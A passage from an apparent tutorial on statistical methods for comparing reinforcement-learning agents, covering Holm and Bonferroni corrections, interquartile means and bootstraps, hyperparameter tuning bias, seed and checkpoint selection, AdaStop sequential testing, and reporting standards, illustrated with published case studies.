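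The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m (where m is the number of tests), the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose a new method beats a baseline on five tasks with these p-values:

| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm |
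|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | significant | 0.004 ≤ 0.010, significant | 0.004 ≤ 0.010, significant |
| 0.011 | significant | 0.011 > 0.010, no | 0.011 ≤ 0.0125, significant |
| 0.015 | significant | 0.015 > 0.010, no | 0.015 ≤ 0.0167, significant |
| 0.030 | significant | 0.030 > 0.010, no | 0.030 > 0.025, stop |
| 0.210 | no | no | no |

Holm's looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose the methods are equal on k of the tasks. When the procedure first rejects one of those k null hypotheses, all k are still among the remaining tests, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the k p-values is that low is at most 5%.

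Correcting for multiple tasks makes differences harder to detect in small experiments. With five runs per method, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided exact permutation test is about 0.008, so no result can pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten tasks. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 70% more runs than at 0.05.

Patterson and colleagues therefore advise running fewer comparisons. For example, a team with a new way of sampling stored experience could add it to DQN and A3C and compare each modified algorithm with its original version. This takes two tests, because the team doesn't need to compare the modified DQN with the original A3C. Which tests to correct for together depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that their method wins "on several tasks" have to correct for all the tasks they tried, including any they left out of the paper.

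### One number for many tasks

A team that wants to know whether a method is better overall can avoid separate tests by combining the tasks into one number, provided that it chooses the number beforehand. Different games award points on different scales, so researchers first normalise the scores. For Atari video games, the usual formula is

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

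A random player then scores 0 and an average human scores 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines the common ways to combine such scores and proposes several others. The invented results below, from three runs of one method on each of four tasks, show how these ways differ.

| Task | Normalised scores | Average |
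|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6, 9, 12 | 9.0 |

- The *mean* of the four task averages is 2.7, almost all of it from task 4.
- The *median* of the task averages is 0.75, halfway between tasks 2 and 3. It would stay the same if every score on task 1 fell to zero.
- The *interquartile mean* pools all twelve scores, drops the lowest three and the highest three, and averages the rest. Here it is 0.82.
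- The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, where a score above 1 counts as no shortfall. Here it is 0.33, and lower is better.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on the same task, averaged over tasks. It doesn't measure by how much X wins. A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example, 67% of runs exceed 0.5 and 33% exceed 1. If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is ahead at every score level, but the curves usually cross on benchmarks with many tasks.

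Agarwal and colleagues recommended estimating uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task separately. Every task keeps its original number of runs in each resample, so the interval describes run-to-run variation on these tasks. It does not account for how the methods might do on other tasks.

#### The 2021 re-analysis

Agarwal and colleagues' main case study used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two or three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper could have reported.

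The published medians were far above or below the medians expected for the same algorithms. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. The sample median was also biased, because its average value depended on the number of runs. The expected median for the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm.

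One test compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores had been raised by a fixed percentage, to find how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement. With the median, reliably detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Using the interquartile mean required far fewer runs.

Re-analysis of other benchmarks gave similar results. On the full Atari benchmark, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which combined score was used. On Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, many published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50 to 70%, and one algorithm had a 40 to 50% probability of improvement over a method it had been reported to beat.

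#### How the tools hold up with few runs

Agarwal and colleagues tested their bootstrap by drawing sets of runs from a pool of 200 and checking how often the interval contained the value for the whole pool. The intervals worked well with about ten or more runs per task but were too narrow with three.

Pooling many tasks makes the bootstrap's estimate of the overall spread more stable, but its standard error of the mean is still too small, however many tasks there are. With three runs per task, it is √(2/3) of the correct value, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for five runs per task and 94% for ten.

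Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues were more sceptical in *AdaStop* (2023). They drew three versions of the intervals from the 2021 data. One was easy to read, but they considered its meaning unclear because it ignored that each game has its own distribution of scores. The other two treated the games as entirely different from one another, and one of them also corrected for multiple comparisons. Both gave intervals too wide to support any conclusion. They suggested grouping similar games as a compromise, and considered how to combine results over many games an open problem.

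They also object that a plot of intervals does not lead to a decision. Agarwal and colleagues had avoided significance tests because readers take "not significant" to mean "no difference". An interval for the difference between two methods answers much of the objection, since it shows whether zero is plausible and how large the difference could be. The methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

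#### Does trimming hide failures?

The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the scores, which are the ones that matter most when failure has serious consequences. On a 26-game benchmark, it could leave out every score from six games on which an agent learned nothing.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports 250 training runs of the DQN algorithm on Cartpole, a simple task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and 30% scored around 250. These scores give a mean of about 89 but an interquartile mean of only about 43, because the interquartile mean discards the top quarter of runs, which contains most of the successes. It also discards the bottom quarter, so a method that succeeded in 80% of its runs would have an interquartile mean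 of 250, the same as a method that succeeded every time.

The interquartile mean gives much narrower intervals than the median and keeps one game from dominating the result, as happens with the mean. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended showing the performance profile next to it, which shows failures as a drop at the low end of the curve. A paper that reports the interquartile mean should add the profile or a plain failure rate.

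### Unequal tuning

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a person or a search program chooses before training. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one with the highest average score. This favours lucky settings as well as good ones, an effect called maximisation bias.

Suppose 20 settings of a new algorithm all perform exactly as well as the baseline, single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the team tries each setting with three runs. Each setting's average has a standard error of 5.8 points, so the best of the 20 averages will be, on average, about 10.8 points above the true value. If the team runs the baseline only at its default setting, the new algorithm will appear about 10.8 points better. If the team also tries six equally good settings for the baseline, the baseline's best average will be about 7.3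 points too high, which still leaves a false lead of about 3.5 points.

According to Patterson and colleagues, a fair comparison must at minimum test the same number of hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and the other has two, a team could test six values for the first algorithm, and three values of one hyperparameter combined with two of the other for the second. With an automatic search program, both algorithms should get the same number of search steps, training steps and seeds.

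Even when these numbers are equal, researchers can tune their own algorithm better because they know it better than its rivals. Patterson and colleagues give an example with Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. A simple algorithm seemed much better than DQN, but DQN's settings had been tuned for a different environment. After they retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, it performed much better. They recommend testing a baseline in an environment where its inventors showed that it works well, since they presumably tuned it carefully there.

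#### Fresh seeds after tuning

Scores reported from the tuning runs keep the maximisation bias. The common remedy is to choose a setting from one set of runs, train it again with new seeds, and report only the new runs, which give an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting.

Patterson and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The team discards many runs, and it may have chosen the wrong setting. If so, the second stage produces a narrow interval for the wrong setting, which understates what the algorithm could do.

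One proposal is to bootstrap the tuning itself. A program resamples the runs of every setting, takes the highest average, and repeats this many times, so the spread of the results includes the uncertainty about which setting is best. As described, the procedure does not remove the upward bias, because every repetition takes a maximum over noisy averages and resampling adds noise. If 20 settings are equally good and each has ten runs with a standard deviation of 10, the ordinary best average is about 5.9 points too high and the bootstrapped one about 8. The method shows how uncertain the tuning is, but the reported score should still come from runs with fresh seeds.

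#### One setting for all tasks

In the benchmark study that also supplied the Cartpole data, Patterson and colleagues measured how often tuning on each task separately leads to a wrong ranking of algorithms. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times per setting, and treated the resulting order as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers with fewer tuning runs and counted how many had the wrong order.

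| Runs used for tuning | CliffWorld | Acrobot | MountainCar | PuddleWorld | LunarLander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 47% | 22% | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 31% | 9% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 14% | 22% | 7% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Their alternative allows each algorithm one setting for all tasks:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times.
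2. Convert each score to the share of all runs on that task, by any algorithm with any setting, that did worse. A score that beat a quarter of the other runs becomes 0.25.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average over all tasks.
4. Train that one setting again on every task, with many new runs.

Averaging over tasks reduces the noise in the third step, so the first step needs fewer runs. The last step is practical because it involves only one setting per algorithm. In one comparison, the algorithms ranked the same as they had with separate tuning for each task. But with a fixed setting, one algorithm that had looked reliable did worse than random play on two of the six tasks, because no single setting suited all of them.

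This benchmark measures how well an algorithm works without tuning for each task. Someone who can tune for one task needs a different experiment. The converted scores also depend on which algorithms are in the pool, since adding a weak one raises the other algorithms' scores.

### Choosing seeds and checkpoints after seeing scores

Patterson and colleagues warn that "the seed is NOT a tuneable hyperparameter". A setting that works well will probably work well again, but a lucky seed doesn't help predict the result of the next run.

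Patterson and colleagues' main case study is the experiment that introduced the SAC algorithm and compared it with an older one, DDPG, on the HalfCheetah task. The original paper used five runs. They followed its description with 30 runs and got a lower average and a wider spread for SAC. They then found in the published code that agents could start with 10,000 random steps, which the paper had not mentioned. Adding these steps brought the average close to the published one, but the spread was still wider.

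Earlier work found that a software library used in such experiments could search over seeds and report only the best. When Patterson and colleagues kept the best five of their 30 seeds, their results came closest to the original figures. For normally distributed scores, this selection raises the average by about 1.4 standard deviations and cuts the spread by more than half.

The match is weak evidence that the original team selected its seeds. The shaded areas in the plots run from the worst run to the best, and this range grows with the number of runs, from about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs to 4.1 with 30. Five runs would therefore look much less variable than 30 even without selection. The case study gives stronger evidence about the baseline, DDPG. Patterson and colleagues concluded that the paper had understated how well DDPG can do on this task, and a possible bug in the software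 around the environment may have put it at a disadvantage.

#### The best checkpoint

An agent can get worse during training, so the last saved network is not always the best. Many teams therefore evaluate the agent at regular intervals and report the highest score, which creates the same bias as picking the best run. If 25 checkpoints are equally good and a single evaluation has a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high.

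On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that two papers had used rules based on the maximum score, while the methods they compared against reported performance at the end of training. Under the rule the CURL paper had used, the older method DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. The difference in score between the two rules was larger than the actual difference between the algorithms.

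*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite error, in which a team reports an agent that is worse than one it already had. A training run produces a long sequence of networks, and nobody knows their true quality exactly. Teams usually report either the final network, which may come from a point when performance had dropped, or the best one found by periodic evaluation, which tests only some of the networks and may miss the best. Experiments with a standard algorithm on simulated control tasks showed that both rules can return an agent well below the best one the run had produced. Some of the training time is then wasted too, because the run had reached the reported performance earlier.

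They recommend choosing the agent by separate validation, with a limit on the computation used for validation. This makes the choice of agent an explicit part of the training method, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same selection rule and evaluation budget. The team also has to score the chosen agent on new episodes, because its validation score is too high, for the reason above. With those precautions, each training run still yields one number, and the ordinary tests apply.

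### Adding runs until the result is significant

A team trains five agents per method, gets p = 0.12, trains five more, and tests again. If it plans to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, each test adds a chance of a false positive. With equal batches and normally distributed scores, the false positive rate is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. With no limit on the number of runs, the team would eventually get a significant result even if the two methods performed equally well. The reported difference would also tend to be too large, as in underpowered experiments, because the team stops when luck has widened the gap.

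Still, fixing the number of runs in advance wastes computation when the difference is large. Medical trials have long used group sequential tests, which allow a limited number of interim checks and split the 5% error rate among them. AdaStop applies this idea to trained agents, using a permutation test. It compares two methods as follows.

1. Before training, the team fixes the batch size N, the maximum number of checks K and the error rate α. Mathieu and colleagues used N = 5, K = 6 and α = 0.05 for four common algorithms.
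2. The team trains N agents with each method and gives each agent one score.
3. The program computes the gap between the two methods' total scores. It then swaps method labels at random, only among runs of the same batch, and recomputes the gap each time.
4. The program sets a boundary that only a small share of the relabelled gaps may exceed. Each check gets a share of α/K, here 0.83%, and whatever one check can't use passes to the next. Relabellings that would already have ended the test at an earlier check no longer count.
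5. If the real gap exceeds the boundary, the test reports a difference and stops. Otherwise the team trains the next batch. After K checks without a difference, the test ends.

If the methods do not differ, the real labelling is no more likely than any other to exceed the boundary, so the chance of a false positive is at most the sum of the shares, which is α.

With five runs per method, the ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 distinct ways. A share of 0.83% therefore covers only one split, the one in which every score of one method is above every score of the other. The scores in the worked example, with averages of 64 and 70, are far from that separation, so AdaStop would require five more runs per method.

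With more than two methods, the program compares the largest gap among all pairs with a boundary set by the largest relabelled gaps. If the gap exceeds the boundary, the program marks that pair as different, removes it, and repeats the comparison with the remaining pairs. This limits the family-wise error rate, as Holm's correction does, and is usually less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons. However, the gaps are in raw points, so one very noisy method can raise the boundary for all the others.

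#### What AdaStop saves and where it can mislead

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on 192 published runs each of SAC and TD3. With batches of four and at most five checks, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per method on average. On the same data, Colas and colleagues needed at least 15 runs per method to reach 80% power with a t-test, Welch's test or the bootstrap.

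Mathieu and colleagues' results for the smallest batches are less believable. They report 28% power with one run per batch and four checks. But four batches of one run allow only 16 relabellings, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.125, and the test as described cannot find a difference at the 0.05 level. The software seems to use a different rule for batches this small. They recommend a total budget (N × K) of at least 30 runs per method, although the test often stops long before that.

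The guarantee also applies only when both methods have the same distribution of scores. In simulations with equal averages but different distributions, AdaStop reported a difference up to 9.5% of the time when one method's scores had two equal peaks, and up to 20% when a tenth of its runs formed a separate high-scoring group. The error rate can therefore exceed 5% when the test is used to compare averages.

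When an experiment reaches its maximum number of runs without detecting a difference, Mathieu and colleagues write that the two agents "perform equally", as they did for SAC and PPO on the Hopper task after 30 runs each. "No decision" would be more accurate, because 30 runs per agent give 80% power only for differences above about 0.7 standard deviations. Mathieu and colleagues also tested each of five tasks separately at a 5% error rate, which allows up to a 23% chance of a false positive on at least one task.

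### An outcome fixed in advance

After an experiment, a researcher can compare agents on many outcomes, such as the final score, the average over training, the best checkpoint or the result on one task. A researcher who looks at all of them and then tests the most promising one has in effect run several tests, even if the paper reports one. Correcting for this afterwards is difficult because nobody knows exactly how many outcomes the researcher considered. Registration prevents this problem by having the researcher write down the main outcome, called the primary endpoint, and the analysis before the runs start.

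In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) tested whether a simplified wiring diagram of the fruit fly brain evolves better agents than randomly rewired versions of it. The agents search for food in a simulated world. Each type of wiring evolved for 600 generations, with ten seeds in each of four environments. The registered primary endpoint was fitness averaged over the whole run, and the secondary endpoint was fitness at generation 550, the last measurement.

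On the primary endpoint, average fitness, Park found no difference between the fly wiring and any of four rewired versions, with median differences between −0.03 and +0.03. On the secondary endpoint, final fitness, the fly wiring was behind two of them by 0.22 and 0.20 (Holm-corrected p = 0.029 and 0.016). Park had registered both endpoints in advance, so readers can see that the difference appeared late in evolution and did not show up in the main test. Without registration, a paper could have presented final fitness as the main result and left out the average.

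In line with the principles described earlier, Park averages the four environments within each seed, because they share the same rewired networks, and then tests the ten seed averages. To claim that two types of wiring perform about equally, Park requires the whole 90% interval to lie within 0.10 of zero. Park set this limit before computing any interval for this purpose but after a first round of experiments, so it was not fully independent of the data. The first round had a programming error in the agents' movement, which Park corrected before repeating the experiment.

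Results for single environments were less stable. In one environment, one of the other rewired versions beat the fly wiring by 0.26 (p = 0.029 after Holm's correction for the number of rewired versions). The correction did not account for testing in four environments, and multiplying p by four to do so gives about 0.12. Park then ran ten more seeds under rules written beforehand, and the fly wiring was ahead by 0.03 in those.

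## Reporting results from simulation studies of learned strategies

Studies of learned strategies usually end in a short claim, such as "agents learn to cooperate" or "method B scores 8% higher". The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Showing that a strategy can emerge takes far fewer runs than showing how often it emerges or how much it helps.

### Matching the claim to the runs

One training run can show that a method is able to produce a strategy, provided the researcher confirms that the agent uses it, for instance by testing the frozen agent in many new episodes. But one run gives almost no information about how often the method produces the strategy.

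Several runs that agree can support a claim about direction, such as "agents that can send signals do better". If signalling made no difference, three pairs of runs would all point the same way one time in four, and six pairs one time in 32. Similarly, Krishnamachari says that the data support a claim about which method is better if the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Estimating how much better one agent is than another takes more runs than showing which is better. Suppose six pairs of runs, each with one run with signalling and one without, differ by 2, 3, 6, 8, 11 and 14 points. The mean difference is 7.3 points, with a 95% t-interval from 2.5 to 12.2. The direction is fairly clear, but the upper end of the interval is about five times the lower end. With 40 pairs and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from 5.9 to 8.8.

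| Evidence | Weak sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One run | "Agents learn to signal to each other." | "In one training run, the agents learned to signal, and they did so in 94 of 100 new episodes. We did not repeat the training." |
| Six pairs of runs | "Signalling raises the score by 7.3 points." | "Agents that could signal scored higher in all six pairs of runs, by 2 to 14 points (mean 7, 95% t-interval 2 to 12)." |
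| 40 pairs of runs | "Signalling significantly improves the score (p < 0.001)." | "Signalling raised the score by about 7 points (95% t-interval 6 to 9, 40 pairs of runs)." |

Even 40 pairs are too few to report the mean to one decimal place, as 7.3. With this spread, it would take about 330 pairs to estimate the mean to within half a point.

Krishnamachari's example compares two ways of ordering jobs on a computer, FIFO (first come, first served) and SRPT (shortest remaining job first). The weak version of the claim is "SRPT improves mean latency by 60% over FIFO". That result could come from a real advantage, one lucky seed or an unrealistic workload. The strong version reports 30 seeds, four levels of load, a 63% to 92% reduction in waiting time depending on the load, and a kind of workload where the advantage shrinks. Krishnamachari says the strong version also specifies a method for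 confidence intervals, but it contains no interval. The range from 63% to 92% shows how the result changes with load, but a reader could easily mistake it for statistical uncertainty.

### Three papers at three levels of evidence

#### Fifty shared seeds

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) ran 50 seeds per method in each of two tasks, enough to make claims about the size of the differences between methods. They studied agents in worlds whose rules change permanently after a hidden sequence of events. In a simulated gene therapy, for example, the agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, and visiting certain sites in the right order makes a worsening illness start to recede. They compared their new method, which learns the hidden sequence from experience, with a baseline that knew the sequence from the start and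 three agents that did not.

Each seed starts every method from the same random state, so each reported difference is the mean of 50 differences between paired runs. The intervals come from 50,000 bootstrap resamples of the seeds. In the therapy task, the new method scored 83.6, 0.1 points below the informed baseline, with an interval from 0.3 below to 0.1 above. "Matches the baseline" is therefore a fair description for anyone who considers half a point unimportant.

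Corazza and colleagues also plotted the final score of every seed. In the therapy task, an agent without memory of the sequence averaged 32.0, but the plot showed a cluster of low-scoring seeds and a wide spread of higher-scoring ones. They report two frequencies for this agent and state what each one counts. The illness began to recede in 42.2% of all test episodes, pooled over seeds, and 50% of the seeds achieved this in most of their episodes. The second figure describes training runs, and they give it a Wilson interval over the 50 seeds.

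Their final scores average each seed's most recent checkpoints, which could have favoured a method with unstable training. They therefore repeated the comparison using only the last checkpoint and reached the same main conclusions.

#### Three seeds, then six more

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a method that corrects a faulty reward function by asking which of two behaviours is better. The tasks were simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gridworld. They first used three seeds, as is typical. To check that the results were not due to the choice of seeds, they then ran the method and four competitors with six more seeds in every task, a total of 120 additional runs.

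They define a seed as an independent run of the whole algorithm. It determines the initial weights of the agent and the reward model, the randomness of the environment, the behaviours chosen for comparison and the simulated answers.

With nine seeds, the new method was significantly better than every competitor at one or more stages of training in three of the four tasks, and no competitor was significantly better once the questions had begun. These results support the claim that the new method performs better, but not a precise estimate of how much better. Testing at several stages also gives each comparison several chances to reach significance. The reported interquartile mean drops the two best and two worst of the nine seeds, so two failed runs would not count towards it.

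Because of computing costs, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stopped the new runs earlier than the original ones in three of the four tasks. The main figure still shows three seeds with standard errors, and the stronger evidence is in the appendix. Analysing the six new seeds separately would have been a cleaner check, because the first three had already produced the pattern that the new ones were meant to test.

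#### One run each, and no ranking

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to serve customers played by another language model. To find out whether the choice of simulated customer matters, they trained one agent with a smaller customer model (gpt-oss-20b) and another with a larger one (gpt-oss-120b), then tested both agents with both customers.

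Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a customer played by a smaller model and another with a customer played by a larger one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger model was ahead with the smaller one, 46.1 to 43.1, and the two agents tied at 44.1 with the larger one. The four-pass results alone would have suggested that agents need to train with the customers they will face. Bao and colleagues declined to rank the two customer models, because the differences were within the spread between repeated evaluations and each agent had been trained only once.

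The rest of the paper doesn't always meet this standard. For example, it reports that agents trained with less informative customers did worse than an agent trained with fully informative ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the 24 comparisons come from only three training runs, tested at four checkpoints and with three kinds of customer, and all of them involve the same run trained with fully informative customers, so if that run was lucky, every comparison is affected.

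They also dismiss gains of about 3 points because three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. With the larger agent model, their new method beat the strongest competitor by 3.6 points on one benchmark, but each method was run only once, so by the same standard that lead is uncertain too. The evidence is better for the smaller model, where all three runs of the new method scored above every competitor's reported result.

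### What a reader needs

Readers can judge a comparison of trained agents only if the paper includes enough information to tell how much its numbers could have varied.

- The number of independent training runs per method and, if generations build on one another, the number of lineages and the length of each.
- What varied between runs. "Five seeds" may refer to five complete executions, as in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, or to five evaluations of one agent.
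- Every run's score, in a table or as dots on a plot, if there are about ten runs per method or fewer. Readers can then see outliers and clusters and do their own tests.
- The interval for the difference between methods, its confidence level and how the researchers computed it. For a bootstrap, this includes whether they resampled runs, episodes or both.
- Failed and excluded runs, with the reason for each exclusion. Bao and colleagues disclose that one agent's training collapsed and that they used its checkpoint from before the collapse.
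- The tuning effort for every method, including the baselines. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list the values that they searched for the reward model, which come to 48 combinations, and they searched them separately for learning a reward function from scratch and for repairing one.
- The training length, and whether scores were still changing at the end. Corazza and colleagues report that two of their agents were still gaining more than a point over the last fifth of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training an insulin-dosing agent for much longer on the repaired reward function eventually made it worse.
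- The stopping rule, meaning how the researchers chose the number of runs and whether they did so before seeing results.

One of Krishnamachari's ten minimum requirements for an evaluation, which papers often omit, is to show where the method does not help. He recommends choosing the test conditions before looking at any results and reporting all of them.

#### Labelling plus-or-minus

Papers use "±" for both the standard deviation and the standard error. Some also use it for half the width of a confidence interval, which is much larger than the standard error when there are few runs. Three runs with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4 could be reported as 70 ± 4.0, 70 ± 2.3 or 70 ± 9.9.

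Bao and colleagues use the sign in all three ways in one paper, but they label each use, so a careful reader can follow. A single convention would be easier, since readers often compare numbers from different tables without rereading the captions.

The label also has to say what varies, such as training runs or repeated evaluations of one agent. Bao and colleagues calculate some of their standard deviations over repeated evaluations of a single trained agent, and they state that their standard errors leave out variation between training runs. Without that statement, a reader would probably assume that "±" shows how much the results would vary if the agent were trained again. A complete label can be as short as "mean of 5 training runs ± standard deviation between runs".

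An asterisk or the word "significant" also needs a label, because it could mean that the difference was tested or only that two intervals do not overlap.

#### What conferences ask for

Conference checklists now cover much of this. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes its checklist in the submission, where reviewers can see the answers. In recent editions, NeurIPS has asked whether a paper reports error bars or similar information for its main experiments. Its guidance asks authors to explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. The paper template of NeurIPS (2026) keeps the checklist, which doesn't count toward the nine-page limit. The reproducibility checklist of AAAI, another large conference, asks for the number of runs behind each reported result.

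NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" to its question about error bars if they justify it, and one of its example justifications is that error bars would take too much computation. This is reasonable for a very large training run. But a paper that answers "no" has no measure of run-to-run variation, so it should claim only what one run supports.

NeurIPS 2026 also asks authors to choose a contribution type. "Concept & Feasibility" is for very original ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate, and another type is for negative results. The first could suit studies with few runs, because such a paper can show that a strategy is learnable without claiming to measure its advantage. A negative result usually needs more runs, as explained earlier.

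### Should simulation studies use significance tests?

*Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (White, Rassweiler and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for avoiding these tests. First, a p-value depends on the number of repetitions, and researchers can run as many as they want. Second, the null hypothesis is false from the start, because a modeller who runs a simulation with two different death rates already knows that the two versions differ. The paper recommends reporting how large the difference is and whether it matters ecologically.

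A numerical example illustrates the first argument. Suppose two methods differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to matter for most purposes, and an experiment measures exactly that difference. With 20 runs per method, p is about 0.75. With 1,000 runs it is 0.025, and with 10,000 it is about 10⁻¹², although the difference between the methods is the same in all three cases.

The strong version of Krishnamachari's scheduling example reports p < 10⁻⁸ at every load. With 30 pairs of runs, this means the better scheduler won on at least 28 of the 30 seeds. Reporting that count would be more informative than the p-value, and the reductions of 63% to 92% matter more than either.

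White and colleagues accept that p-values are useful when samples are limited, as in field and laboratory work. Many simulation studies of trained agents also have limited samples, because training takes a lot of computing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, lacked the resources to run their additional seeds to the end. With few runs, only large gaps reach p < 0.05. The main risk is that such a gap is due to chance alone, which a significance test addresses directly.

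The second argument has some force for trained agents too. Two different training methods almost certainly differ by at least a small amount, so nobody believes the null hypothesis that they are exactly equal. But a researcher who adds a new term to a learning algorithm usually does not know in advance whether it will help, whereas a modeller who raises the death rate may know the direction of the effect. A significant result then means that the researcher has enough data to tell which method is better, with a small chance of being wrong.

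White and colleagues' warning applies most strongly to test episodes, which take little compute even when training takes a lot. With ten thousand episodes from each of two agents, almost any difference between them will be statistically significant. Presenting the result as a comparison of methods is also pseudoreplication, because the episodes come from only one trained agent per method.

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values supports part of each position. It warns that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that nobody should base a conclusion only on whether p falls below a threshold. This agrees with the ecologists' advice to report effect sizes. But the statement does not call for abandoning p-values, which it says can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. That model includes assumptions such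 as independent runs, so a tiny p-value can also mean that the runs were not independent. The statement also asks researchers to fully report the analyses they carried out.

An interval for the difference, in the units of the score, is useful whether there are many runs or few. If runs take little compute, researchers can do many of them, and the resulting narrow interval can show that a significant difference is tiny. Runs that take a lot of compute are usually few, so the interval is wide and shows how much of the difference chance could explain. Researchers can also report a p-value if they chose the test in advance, and it adds the most when there are few runs.

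### How often does a strategy emerge?

Some claims describe how often something happens, such as that pricing programs "usually" learn to keep prices high. Economists have studied this in simulated markets because such programs could raise prices without an agreement between companies. Two studies show how much the number of runs affects what researchers can conclude.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) used a simple learning algorithm that stores a value for each possible price in a table. In each session, two copies set prices in the same market and learned from their profits until both had settled on a stable strategy. The researchers ran about 1,000 sessions for each setting. The copies started learning afresh in every session, so the sessions are independent repetitions. The copies typically settled on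 prices above the competitive level.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the learning algorithm with agents built on GPT-4. The agents set prices over several hundred rounds and kept notes between rounds. The study had about 20 runs for each version of the instructions. These agents also charged more than the competitive price.

The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for the true share of runs that end in high prices. It includes the 50 seeds used in Corazza and colleagues' design, along with smaller and larger numbers of seeds.

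| Runs that ended in high prices | 20 runs | 50 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Half | 30% to 70% | 37% to 63% | 47% to 53% |
| None | 0% to 16% | 0% to 7% | 0% to 0.4% |

With 1,000 sessions, a researcher can state a frequency to within about 3 percentage points and can notice outcomes that occur in one session out of a hundred. With 20 runs, the researcher can justify writing "usually" if all or nearly all runs agree, but not a specific percentage, and would probably miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of a hundred. Twenty runs can still give clear evidence about direction. If every run ended with prices above the competitive level, chance would be a very poor explanation.

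The two studies also differ in what each run repeats. Each session of the older study repeated the entire learning process. The language-model agents all used the same trained model with fixed weights, so their runs measure how much that one model's behaviour varies. A thousand more runs would give a precise frequency for GPT-4 with those instructions, but would not show how often other language models, or a retrained version of GPT-4, would do the same.

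How often a strategy appears across runs also depends on how the strategy is defined. High prices alone could mean that the programs had not learned to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price and checked whether the other punished it by cutting its price too. A share of "collusive" runs is meaningful only if the researchers set such a criterion before counting.

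### What more seeds cannot show

Repeating a training run with new seeds measures the effect of chance within one simulator and one codebase. The simulator's assumptions, the settings and any programming errors are the same in every run, so their effects do not average out.

Bao and colleagues found such an error in their own work. They had selected 150 conversations in which the agent seemed to have missed a detail that the customer gave, and continued each one four times under several conditions. Having the agent ask the customer once to repeat the message seemed to recover 41% of the loss. An audit then showed that the selection script had matched sentences wrongly, and that 39 of the conversations were missing no detail needed for the booking. In the 105 conversations that the script had labelled correctly, asking once recovered 25% of the loss. Continuing each conversation 400 times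 would have made the original estimate more precise but would not have corrected the error.

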